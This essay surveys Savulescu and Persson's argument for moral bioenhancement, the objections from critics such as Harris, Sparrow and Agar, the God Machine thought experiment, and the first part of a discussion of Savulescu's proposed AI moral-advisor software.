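# Julian Savulescu on moral enhancement, catastrophic risk and AI moral advisors

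## Savulescu and the argument from technological catastrophe

Julian Savulescu is a philosopher and medical doctor who works on practical ethics, which deals with concrete questions in medicine, science and public life. He studied medicine at Monash University in Melbourne and received his doctorate there in 1994. He became Uehiro Professor of Practical Ethics at Oxford in 2002 and founded the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics in 2003. He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom edited *Human Enhancement* (2009), a collection on using medicine to improve healthy people. In August 2022 he moved to the National University of Singapore, where he directs the Centre for Biomedical Ethics. He seems to have kept the Oxford chair part-time. His 2025 CV, the National University of Singapore's *Professor Julian Savulescu*, lists him in the chair at 20% of full time since the move, and the Uehiro Oxford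 Institute's *Annual report 2025-26* (2026) lists him on its staff at the same 20%. The Singapore profile page, *Julian Savulescu*, refers to the chair in the past tense, but this is probably loose wording.

Savulescu has defended most kinds of human enhancement. He developed his best-known argument on the subject with Ingmar Persson, a philosopher at the University of Gothenburg. Since 2008 they have argued that science has given people the means to destroy everything worthwhile, that people are not moral enough to be trusted with those means, and that people should therefore look for biomedical ways to become more moral. The later debates about an imagined mind-reading computer called the God Machine and about software that gives moral advice grew out of this argument.

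### What counts as enhancement

Savulescu uses "enhancement" for any change in a person's biology or psychology that raises their chances of a good life. Elizabeth Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, quotes this definition in criticizing him, because he had also said that people are morally obliged to provide enhancements that raise wellbeing. Cognitive enhancement improves intelligence, memory or reasoning. Schooling and coffee both do this, but Persson and Savulescu worry about newer means, such as drugs for Alzheimer's disease and attention disorders that may also improve memory and learning in healthy people.

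Moral enhancement is harder to define. Tom Douglas's *Moral Enhancement* (2008) defines it as giving oneself morally better motives. Persson and Savulescu use the term similarly, to mean strengthening a person's motivation to do what they think they morally ought to do. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they call it moral bioenhancement when the means are biomedical, such as drugs or genetic intervention. Their argument requires that cognitive enhancement can occur without moral enhancement, since greater intelligence increases what a person can do without necessarily changing what they want to do.

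### The five points of 2008

The argument first appeared in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, in a paper whose long title gives most of it away: it begins "The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement" and goes on to call the moral improvement of humanity an "urgent imperative". The paper sums itself up in five points, which the bioethicist John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, reproduced in full before attacking them. In paraphrase:

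1. Causing great harm is fairly easy, and much easier than doing an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, increasingly allows small groups and even single people to harm millions, for instance with nuclear or biological weapons.
3. Very few people are immoral enough to want this, but a population as large as the Earth's will always contain some, unless humanity undergoes extensive moral enhancement. (Drastically shrinking the population, or mass genetic screening and selection, might also do it, but the authors see no morally acceptable way to carry out either.)
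4. Moral enhancement on that scale isn't possible now and probably won't be soon.
5. So scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the badness by speeding it up, until someone finds effective means of moral enhancement and applies them.

The third point is that small individual risks add up across large numbers of people, as some invented figures show. Suppose a million people could each release a lethal engineered virus, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so that year is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. If everyone were half as likely to act, the chance would still be 39%. To bring it down to 1%, everyone would have to be a hundred times less likely to act.

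This is why Persson and Savulescu wanted an enhancement that reaches everyone. They wrote that safe moral enhancement, if it ever comes, should be obligatory, "like education or fluoride in the water", since the people who most need it are the least likely to ask for it. The Prindle Institute (2022), an American ethics centre, gives the example of somebody who plans to start a nuclear war and is unlikely to seek out a morality pill.

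In their 2008 paper, Persson and Savulescu use a lottery to argue that the benefits of science don't justify the risk. They say it would be "almost crazy" to enter a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, and that "we" already live so well that scientific advances offer us only small gains. Fenton's objection to this seems right, since many people live with disease, disability or failing crops, and science could improve their lives enormously. Persson and Savulescu replied in 2011 that their argument rests on giving special weight to even slight risks of the largest catastrophes. This position is more defensible, but it requires more than ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, and someone who rejects the special weighting need not accept the conclusion.

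### Is it easier to harm than to benefit?

Harris found the first point "totally implausible". The 2008 paper had cited the gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007, most of them within a couple of minutes. It had said that one can almost never save 32 lives in so short a time. Harris gave counterexamples. Someone who raises the alarm when a school catches fire may save hundreds. In December 2009 Jasper Schuringa, a passenger on a flight to Detroit with 290 people on board, jumped on a man who was trying to set off a bomb. A nurse can give 32 children polio vaccine on sugar lumps in about the time the shooting took. The objection that the vaccine took decades to develop applies equally to the semi-automatic handgun.

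Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, replied with an everyday example. Anyone who drives through a town could kill a number of people on any day by driving into a crowd. Hardly anyone gets a daily chance to save as many, and most people never get one. Schuringa could save a planeload of people only because someone else had endangered them and he happened to be sitting nearby. The claim that people have more opportunities to kill many than to save many is hard to deny.

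Charity is the most awkward case for them, since by their own figure a person in a rich country could save about 1,350 lives over a lifetime by giving to the best aid agencies. They answer that this depends on huge global inequality and on agencies that other people built. They say a fair comparison would be with a world that had equally efficient "harm agencies" and no laws or security checks to stop people from using them. The reply is clever, but in making it they also concede that institutions can change how easy it is to help or harm, which matters for the rest of the argument.

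Harris and his opponents, Persson and Savulescu, both use smallpox to support their positions. The disease killed at least 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the World Health Organization eradicated it in a campaign from 1967 to 1977. Harris considers this a benefit at least as large as the harm, because the prevention is permanent and goes on saving lives every year. Persson and Savulescu compare what each outcome requires. Eradication took ten years and had to reach every country, including the worst governed. A few people could kill as many far sooner if they released a modified virus from the Russian or American stores in the world's major airports. Spreading the disease takes little knowledge (English settlers did it with infected blankets), while developing a vaccine takes sophisticated research. Even a world with perfect protection against smallpox would remain vulnerable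 to other agents, such as Ebola.

Harris is right that prevention can do good on the same scale as the harm. But the 2008 argument depends on comparing how many people have to cooperate, and for how long, to cause harm and to prevent it. The smallpox example supports Persson and Savulescu on that comparison.

They also give a weaker argument. A killer needs to remove only one of the countless conditions that keep a person alive, and doing so takes away all the good in the rest of that person's life. A rescuer secures only one of those conditions and therefore, they say, can't take credit for everything that follows. They compare a life to a house of cards. But just before this, they define benefiting someone as making that person better off than he or she would have been without the act. By that definition, pulling a drowning child out of a pond gives her exactly the good that drowning her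 would have taken away.

The claim that harming is easier than benefiting is more convincing when applied to the species as a whole. Persson and Savulescu call an act that makes worthwhile life on this planet impossible forever Ultimate Harm. Nobody can provide an ultimate benefit, an act that guarantees worthwhile life forever. Harris objected that if a madman can end the world with a doomsday machine, a good person can save it just as fast by killing him first. Persson and Savulescu agree, but reply that another madman or an asteroid may come along tomorrow. Defenders have to succeed every time, because one successful attack is enough to end the world. Harris himself writes that nobody can *ensure* safety. The argument about catastrophe needs only this narrower claim, which his counterexamples don't refute.

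### How bad is scientific progress?

Harris read the fifth point as a call to put cognitive enhancement on hold. He objected that while people wait for a moral enhancement that may never arrive, others will die of causes that faster science might have prevented. He also pointed out that much of the danger does not come from wickedness. Asteroids, new diseases and negligence could be just as deadly, and improving people's motives would not prevent an asteroid strike.

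Persson and Savulescu protested that they had called scientific progress worse only "in one respect" and had expressly left open whether the good outweighs the bad. They also said that moral enhancement is necessary but not sufficient for safety, so their view allows that stupidity and accidents are dangers too. The first protest is fair, given the wording of the summary, but Harris and Fenton both quote other passages from the 2008 paper that sound much less neutral. In one, Persson and Savulescu say that the growth of knowledge will be bad for us even when it comes by traditional means.

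In the 2011 reply they mention a subsequent paper in which they go further and speculate that technological development became worse *all things considered* around the middle of the twentieth century, when it first supplied the means of Ultimate Harm. They apply this judgement only for as long as people cannot handle those means responsibly, and they don't extend it back to the Stone Age. They still want scientific research to continue, because moral bioenhancement depends on it, and they want some of it directed to that purpose.

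### The argument of *Unfit for the Future*

*Unfit for the Future* (2012) presents the argument at book length. As Persson and Savulescu's *Summary of Unfit for the Future* (2015) makes clear, the book also starts from the ease of causing harm. It then adds an account of why people are so badly placed to deal with the danger.

For nearly all of their history, humans lived in groups small enough for everyone to know everyone, with tools that affected only their immediate surroundings. Persson and Savulescu think human morality is adapted to those conditions. In *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement* (2017), they hypothesize that morality evolved to serve small cooperative groups competing for resources. According to *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* (2022), people therefore care much more about the near future and those close to them than about distant strangers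 and large numbers of people. The book adds that people feel less responsible for what they fail to do than for what they do, and even less responsible for harms to which they contribute only a small share.

As evidence of how hostile people can be to outsiders, the 2011 paper cites a claim that in pre-industrial societies one young man in three dies in a fight with other men. It also cites Steven Pinker's calculation that the wars of the twentieth century would have killed two billion people, instead of 100 million, if the death rate had matched that of a typical tribal society. Pinker's figure is awkward for Persson and Savulescu's case because, if it is right, the rate fell twentyfold without biomedical enhancement. They answer that weapons have improved too, and that a single outbreak of violence could now be catastrophic.

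The next premise is that the power to cause catastrophe is spreading. Around 1950, a handful of states acquired the power to destroy the world. In this century, Persson and Savulescu wrote in 2011, perhaps millions of people will acquire the power to destroy life on Earth, through biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism. They treat AI only as one of several technologies that people could misuse. They draw on the astronomer Martin Rees, whose book *Our Final Century* had already warned that one person might soon be able to cause millions of deaths.

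The book adds to the five points of 2008 the claim that liberal democracies deal badly with distant or global harms. Voters have the biases just described, so a party that asks them to consume less for the sake of foreigners and people not yet born will tend to lose to a party that doesn't. Liberal democracies also protect privacy, which makes it harder to catch a would-be mass killer early. If moral enhancement fails, drastic restrictions on freedom may be the only protection left. Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, cite a review in which Richard Joyce complains that the book neglects non-authoritarian ways of improving morality within a democracy. The smallpox campaign is also evidence against the claim about democracies. Rich democracies supported it when most of them no longer had the disease, although they also stood to save the cost of vaccinating their own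 people.

Persson and Savulescu doubt that education can make people moral enough in time. They argue that despite moral teaching since Confucius, the Buddha and Socrates, people's morals have improved little compared with technology. They think this is because being good requires not only knowing what is good but also a motive strong enough to overcome selfish and xenophobic impulses. Harris thinks that education, public disapproval and law have already reduced racism dramatically. Persson and Savulescu respond by pointing to Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s, and they cite Harris's own remark that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should.

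Persson and Savulescu conclude that people should look for biomedical means of moral enhancement. They argue that the core moral dispositions are altruism and a sense of justice, and that both have a biological basis. As evidence, they cite similarities between identical twins and the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen's claim that women have on average a greater capacity for empathy than men. This is the weakest part of the argument. Twins may resemble each other in a trait that no drug can change, and Persson and Savulescu themselves wrote in 2008 that treatment is possible in practice "only to a very small extent". In 2011 they admitted that discovering the techniques will take time, "quite possibly too much time". In 2017 they added that they never meant bioenhancement as a "magic bullet" and that it belongs alongside cultural and social measures.

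The argument also covers two different dangers. In 2008 the threat came from a tiny number of people with terrible intentions. In the book, the most prominent example used to support moral bioenhancement is climate change, as Nicholas Agar observes in *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous*, and that threat comes from billions of people with ordinary intentions. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (2020) makes a similar division between deliberate weapons and harms that people let happen through apathy, such as antibiotic resistance. A modest improvement in most people's motives would help the climate, and it wouldn't matter much if a programme missed a few people, but the danger of an engineered virus comes entirely from those few. The case for compulsion rests mainly on the danger of deliberate weapons, while the hope that an imperfect treatment might do some good rests mainly on harms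 like climate change.

### Science, politics and dangerous people

Biologists will need much more science to invent moral bioenhancement, and on this account more science means more danger. Fenton calls this a "damned if you do, damned if you don't" situation. Further research would give the morally corrupt minority better weapons, but without it nobody would ever develop the moral enhancement that was supposed to save everyone. She adds that cognitive enhancement might itself prevent a catastrophe, for example by producing better climate scientists.

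Emma Gordon and Viola Ragonese (2022), in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, make a stronger version of this point. If cognitive enhancement has to wait for moral enhancement, and moral enhancement needs discoveries that cognitive enhancement would bring sooner, each delays the other. They suggest introducing cognitive enhancement in two stages. First, regulators would allow it only for researchers who work on moral enhancement. Once a safe and effective moral enhancer exists, members of the public could have cognitive enhancement, provided they accept moral enhancement first.

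Whether the objection succeeds depends on what Persson and Savulescu are asking for. In some passages of the 2008 paper, they say everybody must be morally enhanced before the risk becomes acceptable, and the objection succeeds against that demand. But the paper's final conclusion is only that *research* into moral enhancement must accompany research into cognitive enhancement, which requires no delay but also offers no protection in the meantime. Gordon and Ragonese's plan would shorten the wait, but it has its own weakness, because a biomedical researcher with an enhanced mind is among the people best able to build a dangerous virus.

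Carter and Gordon argue that one cannot promote moral enhancement while holding back cognitive enhancement. In their view, cognitive enhancement aims at a person's cognitive flourishing, which includes wisdom as well as knowledge. They imagine Derek, who memorises sports statistics until he can no longer manage his relationships or make everyday decisions. He knows more facts than most people, but his cognitive life is still defective. Because wisdom is also a moral good, they argue, anyone who properly aims at cognitive enhancement is already aiming at some moral improvement, and moral enhancement in turn has to improve certain cognitive capacities. This is plausible as an account of a good mind, but it is a weaker objection to the 2008 argument, which is about what actual drugs would do. A pill that improves memory and concentration would help a bioterrorist even if it fell short of some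 ideal of enhancement.

Robert Sparrow (2013), in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, disagrees with Persson and Savulescu about the cause of these threats. He argues that climate change, war and terrorism come mostly from economic and political inequality within and between countries. He adds that some societies have avoided many of these threats for long periods without altering anyone's brain, and that changing the institutions that reward selfish and short-term behaviour would do more good than any drug programme. His argument is convincing for climate change and most wars, but less so for the lone killer with a virus, who might also appear in a fair society.

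Sparrow's other objection is the bootstrapping problem. If people are collectively too flawed to handle the technology they have, why trust them, or the institutions they create, with a technology for altering motives? An authoritarian government could use it to make its citizens docile, which is probably easier than making them good. To prevent that, a country would need strong democratic institutions, effective regulation and citizens who can resist demagogues. Sparrow says a country with all of these might well be able to deal with its other dangers without moral enhancement.

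Sparrow says that Persson and Savulescu acknowledge the problem in an earlier paper but don't address it. Their view of human weakness suggests a partial answer. If people mostly know what is right but fail to do it, they might agree in a calm moment to bind themselves, as smokers do when they throw away their cigarettes. But this only helps with voluntary enhancement by people who already mean well. In 2008 Persson and Savulescu argued for compulsory enhancement of people who don't, which requires somebody to hold the power Sparrow is worried about.

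Phil Torres, who writes on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final), has also engaged with the thesis. A review in the journal *Futures*, *Phil Torres's Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing*, describes Torres as an existential risk theorist with extensive knowledge of "agential risk". Torres (2016) explains in *Agential Risks* that a powerful technology causes a catastrophe only when someone uses it, whether by mistake or as an act of terror, and that the field had studied the technologies while neglecting the people who use them.

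A year later, Torres (2017) applied this to *Unfit for the Future* in *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks*, arguing that moral bioenhancement could reduce the threat from some kinds of malicious agent and significantly increase it from others. On Persson and Savulescu's definition, a treatment counts as moral bioenhancement if it strengthens people's motivation to do what they think they ought to do. Such a treatment would also strengthen that motivation in someone who sincerely thinks that humanity ought to end. Torres concludes that moral bioenhancement should be either compulsory or unavailable to the public. But compulsion wouldn't obviously help with someone who holds that belief, unless the treatment changed the belief as well.

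## Whether moral bioenhancement would work and leave people free

### What a drug would have to do

The case for moral bioenhancement depends on finding a treatment that works. Persson and Savulescu admitted in *Unfit for the Future* that nobody had yet found a biomedical means with sufficiently precise effects, and that perhaps nobody ever would. They attributed this to the field being young, in a passage quoted in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to be desirable* (2014). People also disagree about what would count as working.

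Sparrow complains that the advocates fail to distinguish three different effects. A treatment might change only what people do. Sedative gas, for example, can stop an assault without morally improving the attacker. A treatment might also change how people feel, as some familiar drugs already do. Alcohol can make a timid person brave, and ecstasy encourages compassion. Whether such feelings lead to better conduct depends on the situation. The warmth that ecstasy induces may make someone behave worse than usual when the right thing to do is to follow an abstract principle or help people far away.

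Many accounts of morality go further than either of these and require people to act for the right reasons. When we admire someone for helping a person in need, we assume they wouldn't have felt the same urge if there had been no need. By this standard, a drug would have to make people loving only towards what deserves love, and brave only in a just cause. Sparrow doubts that any of the chemicals under discussion could do this.

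Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can accept a less demanding standard of moral enhancement. For preventing a catastrophe, they seem to be right, because fewer attacks would be good whatever people's reasons for not attacking. But by that standard, a well-timed glass of whisky also counts as moral enhancement, as Sparrow points out. Persson and Savulescu's own definition falls somewhere in between, because it requires a stronger motive to do what one thinks is right but doesn't require correct moral beliefs.

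### The evidence from drugs

Sparrow notes that Savulescu and Persson concentrate on oxytocin, propranolol and serotonin. Propranolol is a beta-blocker that doctors prescribe for high blood pressure and anxiety. In 2012 Sylvia Terbeck and colleagues, including Savulescu, gave 36 white volunteers a single 40 mg dose or a placebo, without telling them which. An hour or two later the volunteers took the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort faces and words when, for example, black faces share a response key with unpleasant words. Only the placebo group showed a bias in favour of white people. The drug made no difference to the racial attitudes the volunteers openly reported.

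This is weak evidence for moral enhancement. The sample was small, the experimenters looked only at the first hours after one dose, and a reaction-time score is only an indirect measure of behavior. In 2019 Patrick Forscher and colleagues pooled almost 500 studies that tried to change implicit biases, and found that changing the scores did not reliably change behavior.

The evidence for oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, is no better. In a well-known 2005 experiment, men who inhaled oxytocin trusted strangers with more money in an investment game. Carolyn Declerck and colleagues, including one of the original experimenters, repeated the study in 2020 with several hundred men and found no effect on trust under the original conditions. In 2011, Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported that oxytocin made Dutch men favour their own group more strongly. If that result is correct,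 oxytocin strengthens one of the biases Persson and Savulescu most want to weaken.

Persson and Savulescu's most practical example is a crude one, hormonal castration. It lowers paedophiles' sex drive and so, they argue, reduces the risk of child abuse more than any form of cognitive enhancement does. They concede that it also takes away sexual enjoyment, and would prefer a treatment that redirected the desire towards adults. The example shows that a biological treatment can weaken one dangerous desire, but not that anyone can strengthen altruism or a sense of justice.

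### Uneven improvement

Nicholas Agar thinks a drug that reliably raised empathy would probably make people's moral judgement worse. He accepts in *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous* that a treatment could in principle give everyone the outlook of a committed environmentalist such as Rachel Carson. But he doubts that a pill or injection would produce better judgements directly. It would act on one ingredient of moral judgement, such as empathy, reasoning or commitment, and leave the others as they were. He thinks ordinary people judge fairly well because these ingredients are in balance, and that too much of one is as bad as too little.

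Agar's main example is a mother who steals a dialysis machine from a hospital and sells it on eBay to pay for a better education for her child. She has given far too much weight to her own child and too little to the idea that people with similar needs deserve similar treatment. *Is Moral Bioenhancement Dangerous?* (Drake 2016) discusses this example at length. Agar also thinks that unusually strong moral commitment could turn people into terrorists.

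Drake replies that moral capacities vary along a continuum, so having more of one than is normal need not mean having too much. On average, women score higher than men on empathy and give more to charity, and nobody thinks this makes their moral judgement worse. A drug that raised an average man's empathy to the female average would leave him well within the normal range.

He also denies that the normal balance is good. He imagines a parent who can send a child to MIT for $160,000 or to Pennsylvania State University for $120,000. At his figure of $14.21 per child, the $40,000 saved would vaccinate about 2,815 children in sub-Saharan Africa against several deadly diseases. Most people would think it normal to choose MIT, yet the choice may do far more harm than stealing one dialysis machine.

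Drake's objections defeat Agar's claim that attempts at significant improvement would almost inevitably make things worse, but such attempts could still make things worse in practice. The mother in Agar's example has plenty of empathy, but all of it is for one child. A drug that deepened people's attachment to those close to them would make her mistake more common, so a useful drug would have to widen people's concern.

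### Harris and the freedom to fall

John Harris's best-known objection to moral bioenhancement is about freedom. In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris takes this to mean that even God could not have made wrongdoing impossible while leaving people free. He thinks freedom occupies the whole gap between knowing what is good and doing it. He argues that "there is no virtue in doing what you must", because people who cannot do wrong do not choose the good.

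Harris adds that moral enhancement of the emotions bypasses reasoning. He argues that hatred of a racial group, unlike a brute reaction such as a fear of spiders, usually rests on beliefs that can be shown to be false, so the obvious remedy is education, perhaps with the help of cognitive enhancement. He also doubts that a drug could remove bad aversions and leave good ones alone. Drawing on the philosopher Peter Strawson, he argues that a strong aversion to someone who tortures the people we love is part of morality, and a treatment that dulled hostility in general might dull that too.

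Persson and Savulescu reply that sympathy is always *for* something, such as another person's suffering. Enhancing the capacity for sympathy means making someone feel more of it when there is reason to, and a drug that clouded people's awareness of suffering could not do that. They also challenge Harris on weakness of will, where a person knows what is right but fails to do it. Harris had described the cure as "stiffening the sinews", in Shakespeare's phrase. Persson and Savulescu say this can only mean strengthening motivation, which is what they had already proposed.

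This definition of successful enhancement is acceptable, but it makes success harder to achieve, since a drug that simply filled people with warmth would not qualify. It brings Persson and Savulescu closer than their critics acknowledge to Sparrow's demand that people act for the right reasons. It also moves their idea of enhancement further from anything a beta-blocker has done.

On freedom itself, they offered in 2011 an argument meant to work whatever the truth about free will:

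- Suppose people can be free even though earlier causes fully determine what they choose. Then a treatment merely changes the causes, so that people more often do what they think is good. They act as a morally perfect person would act now, and are no less free.
- Suppose instead that people are free only because nothing fully determines their choices. Then the treatment can't fully determine them either, and people's freedom limits how well it can work.

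Both halves of the argument are open to objection. Someone who thinks that freedom and determinism are compatible may still deny that a choice is free if another person installed the motive behind it. And if freedom depends on brain processes not being fully determined, a drug might make them more so, which the argument assumes it couldn't. The second half is also hard to reconcile with the 2008 paper, which called for enhancement on a scale that would *ensure* safety.

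A comparison between men and women supports their case better. They had suggested that moral bioenhancement might consist of making men in general as sympathetic as women in general. Harris discusses a similar "feminization" of men and agrees that there is no reason to think women are less free. If so, a greater capacity for sympathy doesn't in itself make anyone less free. In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, Tom Douglas similarly argues against Harris that a treatment that gave someone an overpowering urge to donate to charity might restrict their freedom, but one that weakened a bias or a temptation need not.

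Sparrow agrees that people who take such drugs themselves may keep or even increase their autonomy. He is concerned about treatment that some people impose on others. Following Jürgen Habermas, he argues that a teacher has to be ready to justify a moral lesson and might lose the argument, even to a pupil. Someone who adjusts another person's brain treats that person as an object, and the only question is whether the method works. Sparrow therefore thinks that education and a drug could cause the same change in a brain but affect the person's freedom differently. The moral-advice software that Savulescu later proposed seems to avoid this objection, since a user can reject the advice.

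Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, considers an objection of this relational kind and finds that it has the drawback of fitting less well with Neil Levy's parity principle, which is roughly the view that changing a mind by acting on the brain is no worse in itself than changing it by other means. That drawback seems acceptable. Who changes whom, and whether the person being changed can answer back, matters a good deal in politics, and it is not obvious why medicine should be different.

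### The freaky mechanism and the locked room

Harris's claim that virtue requires the freedom to fall faces a separate difficulty, based on a 1969 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In Persson and Savulescu's adaptation of his example, you weigh the reasons for and against an act and decide to do what is right. Unknown to you, your brain contains a "freaky mechanism" that would have forced you to decide rightly if you had been about to decide otherwise, but it never had to intervene. You could not have chosen wrongly, but you acted for the same reasons as a person without the mechanism, and you seem to deserve just as much praise.

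If that is right, people can be responsible for an act even if they could not have done otherwise, contrary to a common principle about responsibility. Persson and Savulescu add that the mechanism isn't moral enhancement, since it takes away people's ability to decide wrongly without changing their motives.

Harris compared the case to being in a room that you don't know is locked, and said you would certainly not be free to leave. Persson and Savulescu agree, but say you can still *stay* freely. In their version, you don't know whether the door is locked and could get up to check, but you don't bother because you want to stay anyway. You freely refrain from checking, and it would be odd if whether you stay freely depended on a lock you chose not to test.

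In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) answered with three cases of unnoticed loss. An official cancels your passport without telling you, and you happen never to travel. A seriously ill man hoards painkillers so that he can end his life if he needs to, and someone swaps them for sugar pills, but he never tries to use them. A machine wipes out Harris's Italian while he sleeps, and he dies before he has occasion to speak it. Harris says each victim has lost something real, despite never trying to use it.

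Harris is surely right about this, but his cases don't refute the Frankfurt-style argument. The would-be traveller was not free to go abroad, but he also stayed at home for his own reasons. Persson and Savulescu need only the second point to show that good conduct can still deserve praise when bad conduct is impossible. They accept that the mechanism takes away a freedom. The remaining question is how much that freedom is worth when all it allows is murder or torture.

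### The God Machine

Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, took the freaky mechanism and extended it to everyone. The God Machine is an imagined computer that monitors all the mental states of every human being and can alter them within nanoseconds, without the person noticing. It acts only to prevent grossly immoral behaviour such as murder, torture and rape. When somebody is about to decide on such an act, or has just decided, the machine makes them change their mind or forget about the whole thing. (Persson and Savulescu say that one may also imagine it preventing such acts when they are unintentional.)

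It leaves everything else alone, including petty theft and tax evasion, because interfering with freedom is bad in itself and only preventing something worse, such as a killing, can justify it. Persson and Savulescu also use this restriction to answer Harris's complaint that nobody could learn from moral mistakes any more. People could still learn from small ones, and nothing they might learn from torturing a child would justify the torture. Here Persson and Savulescu cite Ivan Karamazov, who in Dostoevsky's novel asks why anyone should know good and evil "when it costs so much".

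Harris compared the machine to selling yourself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu prefer to compare it to law, which also restricts freedom without making people slaves. They admit that the machine goes further, because people can break a law and risk punishment, but the machine makes them unable to commit the crime. In an earlier passage quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, they say the absence of victims would outweigh any loss of freedom. The same review quotes the philosopher David DeGrazia's warning that "we should not exaggerate the value of freedom."

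They also compare the machine with the Christian God. Billions of people are comfortable with the idea of an all-knowing God who reads every mind, and they don't accuse him of violating their privacy. The machine would also stop the torture of children, which God could do but doesn't. A believer might answer that God is perfectly good and a machine can go wrong, to which they reply that a God who permits atrocities gives us some reason to doubt his perfection. The comparison is probably fair to some believers, but it overlooks the fact that people would have to build the machine and decide what it does, and someone who trusts God has no particular reason to trust those people.

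Harris also worries that such a machine would have to think for itself and might reason its way to something monstrous. It might conclude that beautiful sights lead people into temptation, and arrange for all future children to be born blind. He accuses his opponents of changing their position without noticing. In 2008 they wanted enhancement strong enough to *ensure* that nobody would use weapons of mass destruction, but by 2016 they were speaking of better *motivation*. This criticism has some merit, because moral enhancement as they now define it doesn't provide the guarantee they originally asked for, and the God Machine, which would, isn't moral enhancement by their own account.

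### The kind slave-master

Sparrow's objection to the God Machine would stand even if it worked perfectly. He borrows from Philip Pettit the idea that freedom means not being under another's power. Most people would say that a slave is still unfree if the master could thwart all of the slave's plans but happens to be kind and never interferes. The God Machine might intervene only on would-be murderers, but its technique could control anyone's motives about anything. Sparrow concludes that it takes away people's freedom altogether, including that of people who never think of killing anyone.

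Harris asked who would review the machine's work. In their 2016 paper, Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could do so regularly. If people began to commit some borderline act more often, the assembly could add it to the list of acts to prevent. Some acts, such as killing or torturing innocent people without their consent, would always be on the list, and others would always be permitted. If members of the assembly were about to change either group, the machine would intervene in their decision. Persson and Savulescu accept that this limits democracy and defend it by pointing to Hitler's rise to power in 1933.

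This meets part of the objection. On Pettit's view, a power does not dominate people if they effectively control how it is used, which is why a citizen under decent laws differs from a slave. Many constitutions also prevent an ordinary majority from removing some rights. But the machine would have power over the assembly's members too. It changes people's minds without their noticing, so if it began to interfere with more than the agreed list, the people responsible for catching the error might be unable to think that anything was wrong. A constitutional court can't alter its critics' minds in this way. The assembly's review would be useful only if the machine couldn't alter the reviewers' minds, but then it couldn't prevent them from committing murder either.

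Persson and Savulescu did not expect anyone to build the machine in the foreseeable future, if ever. They wanted to know whether anything could rationally justify most people's revulsion at the idea. Sparrow thinks such a fanciful case teaches us little about real drugs, and he is mostly right, because real drugs are neither precise nor infallible. But his point about power does apply to them, since an official who can dose people without their agreement has some of the same power over them.

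### Duty and compulsion

In 2008, Persson and Savulescu called for safe, effective moral enhancement to be both "obligatory" and "compulsory", which are different claims. People can have a duty to do something, such as keeping a promise to a friend, without anyone being entitled to force them. If moral enhancement made people less likely to harm others, they might well have a duty to take it. Forcing them to take it needs a further argument, and Persson and Savulescu's is that the people who most need the treatment are the least likely to want it.

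Savulescu, Douglas and Persson, in *Reply to Commentaries*, are more cautious about autonomy. They say that a treatment can restrict the freedom to do wrong and still preserve autonomy, most plausibly when the person freely chooses it and it weakens a desire that was limiting their autonomy. Compulsory treatment fails the first condition. They add that enhancement might sometimes be justified even when it undermines autonomy.

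The Serbian philosopher Vojin Rakić defends voluntary moral enhancement. Like Persson and Savulescu, he thinks Harris passes too quickly over the gap between what people believe is right and what they do. Moral enhancement might close that gap even if cognitive enhancement does not. But Rakić thinks people should decide for themselves whether to take it, and he accuses Persson and Savulescu of a "survival-at-any-cost bias", meaning that they treat humanity's survival as worth any sacrifice, including freedom. Harris had already said that he would not wish to give up freedom to survive, though he admitted he might lack the courage when the time came.

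Rakić objects to governments giving people the treatment against their will. Persson and Savulescu's argument about determinism doesn't address this objection, because it concerns only whether people choose freely after the treatment. A better reply is that would-be mass killers won't volunteer, though this has much less force where the danger is climate change.

The argument for compulsion also depends heavily on the treatment being "safe" and "effective", as Harris noticed. It is hard to see how anyone could show that a drug is effective against mass murder. If one person in a million would release a lethal virus in a given year, a year-long trial would need tens of millions of people to show that the drug had halved the rate. A government would have to impose the drug on everyone before knowing whether it worked on the people it was meant for.

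## The artificial moral advisor and its critics

Savulescu has also proposed improving people's moral decisions with software. Users would be free to ignore it, unlike a compulsory drug or the God Machine. In *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, Savulescu and Maslen (2015) imagined a "moral AI" that would monitor conditions affecting people's moral decisions, make people aware of their biases and advise them on what to do.

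In *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, Klincewicz (2016) quotes their design at length before criticising it. The software shows the user a list of values, such as helping others, obeying the law and protecting the environment, and the user gives each one a weight between 0 and 1. For any decision, the software scores how far each option upholds each value, from 1 (fully upholds) to −1 (fully compromises), and scales the scores by the user's weights.

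Savulescu and Maslen give the example of a user who assigns a weight of 1 to not harming others, 0.5 to legality and 0 to the environment. Suppose this user is a farmer choosing between two legal pesticides, and the software adds up the weighted scores. The first pesticide is completely safe for farm workers but poisons the river, so it scores 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 1.5. The second does not harm the river but is less safe for workers, so it scores 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1. The software recommends the first. If the farmer had given the environment a weight of 0.5, the totals would be 1 and 1.5, and the software would recommend the second.

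The software would also observe what the user does and adjust the weights to match. This seems like a mistake, because someone who keeps meaning to give to charity but never does would gradually get advice suited to a person who doesn't care about charity.

### Helping people meet their own standards

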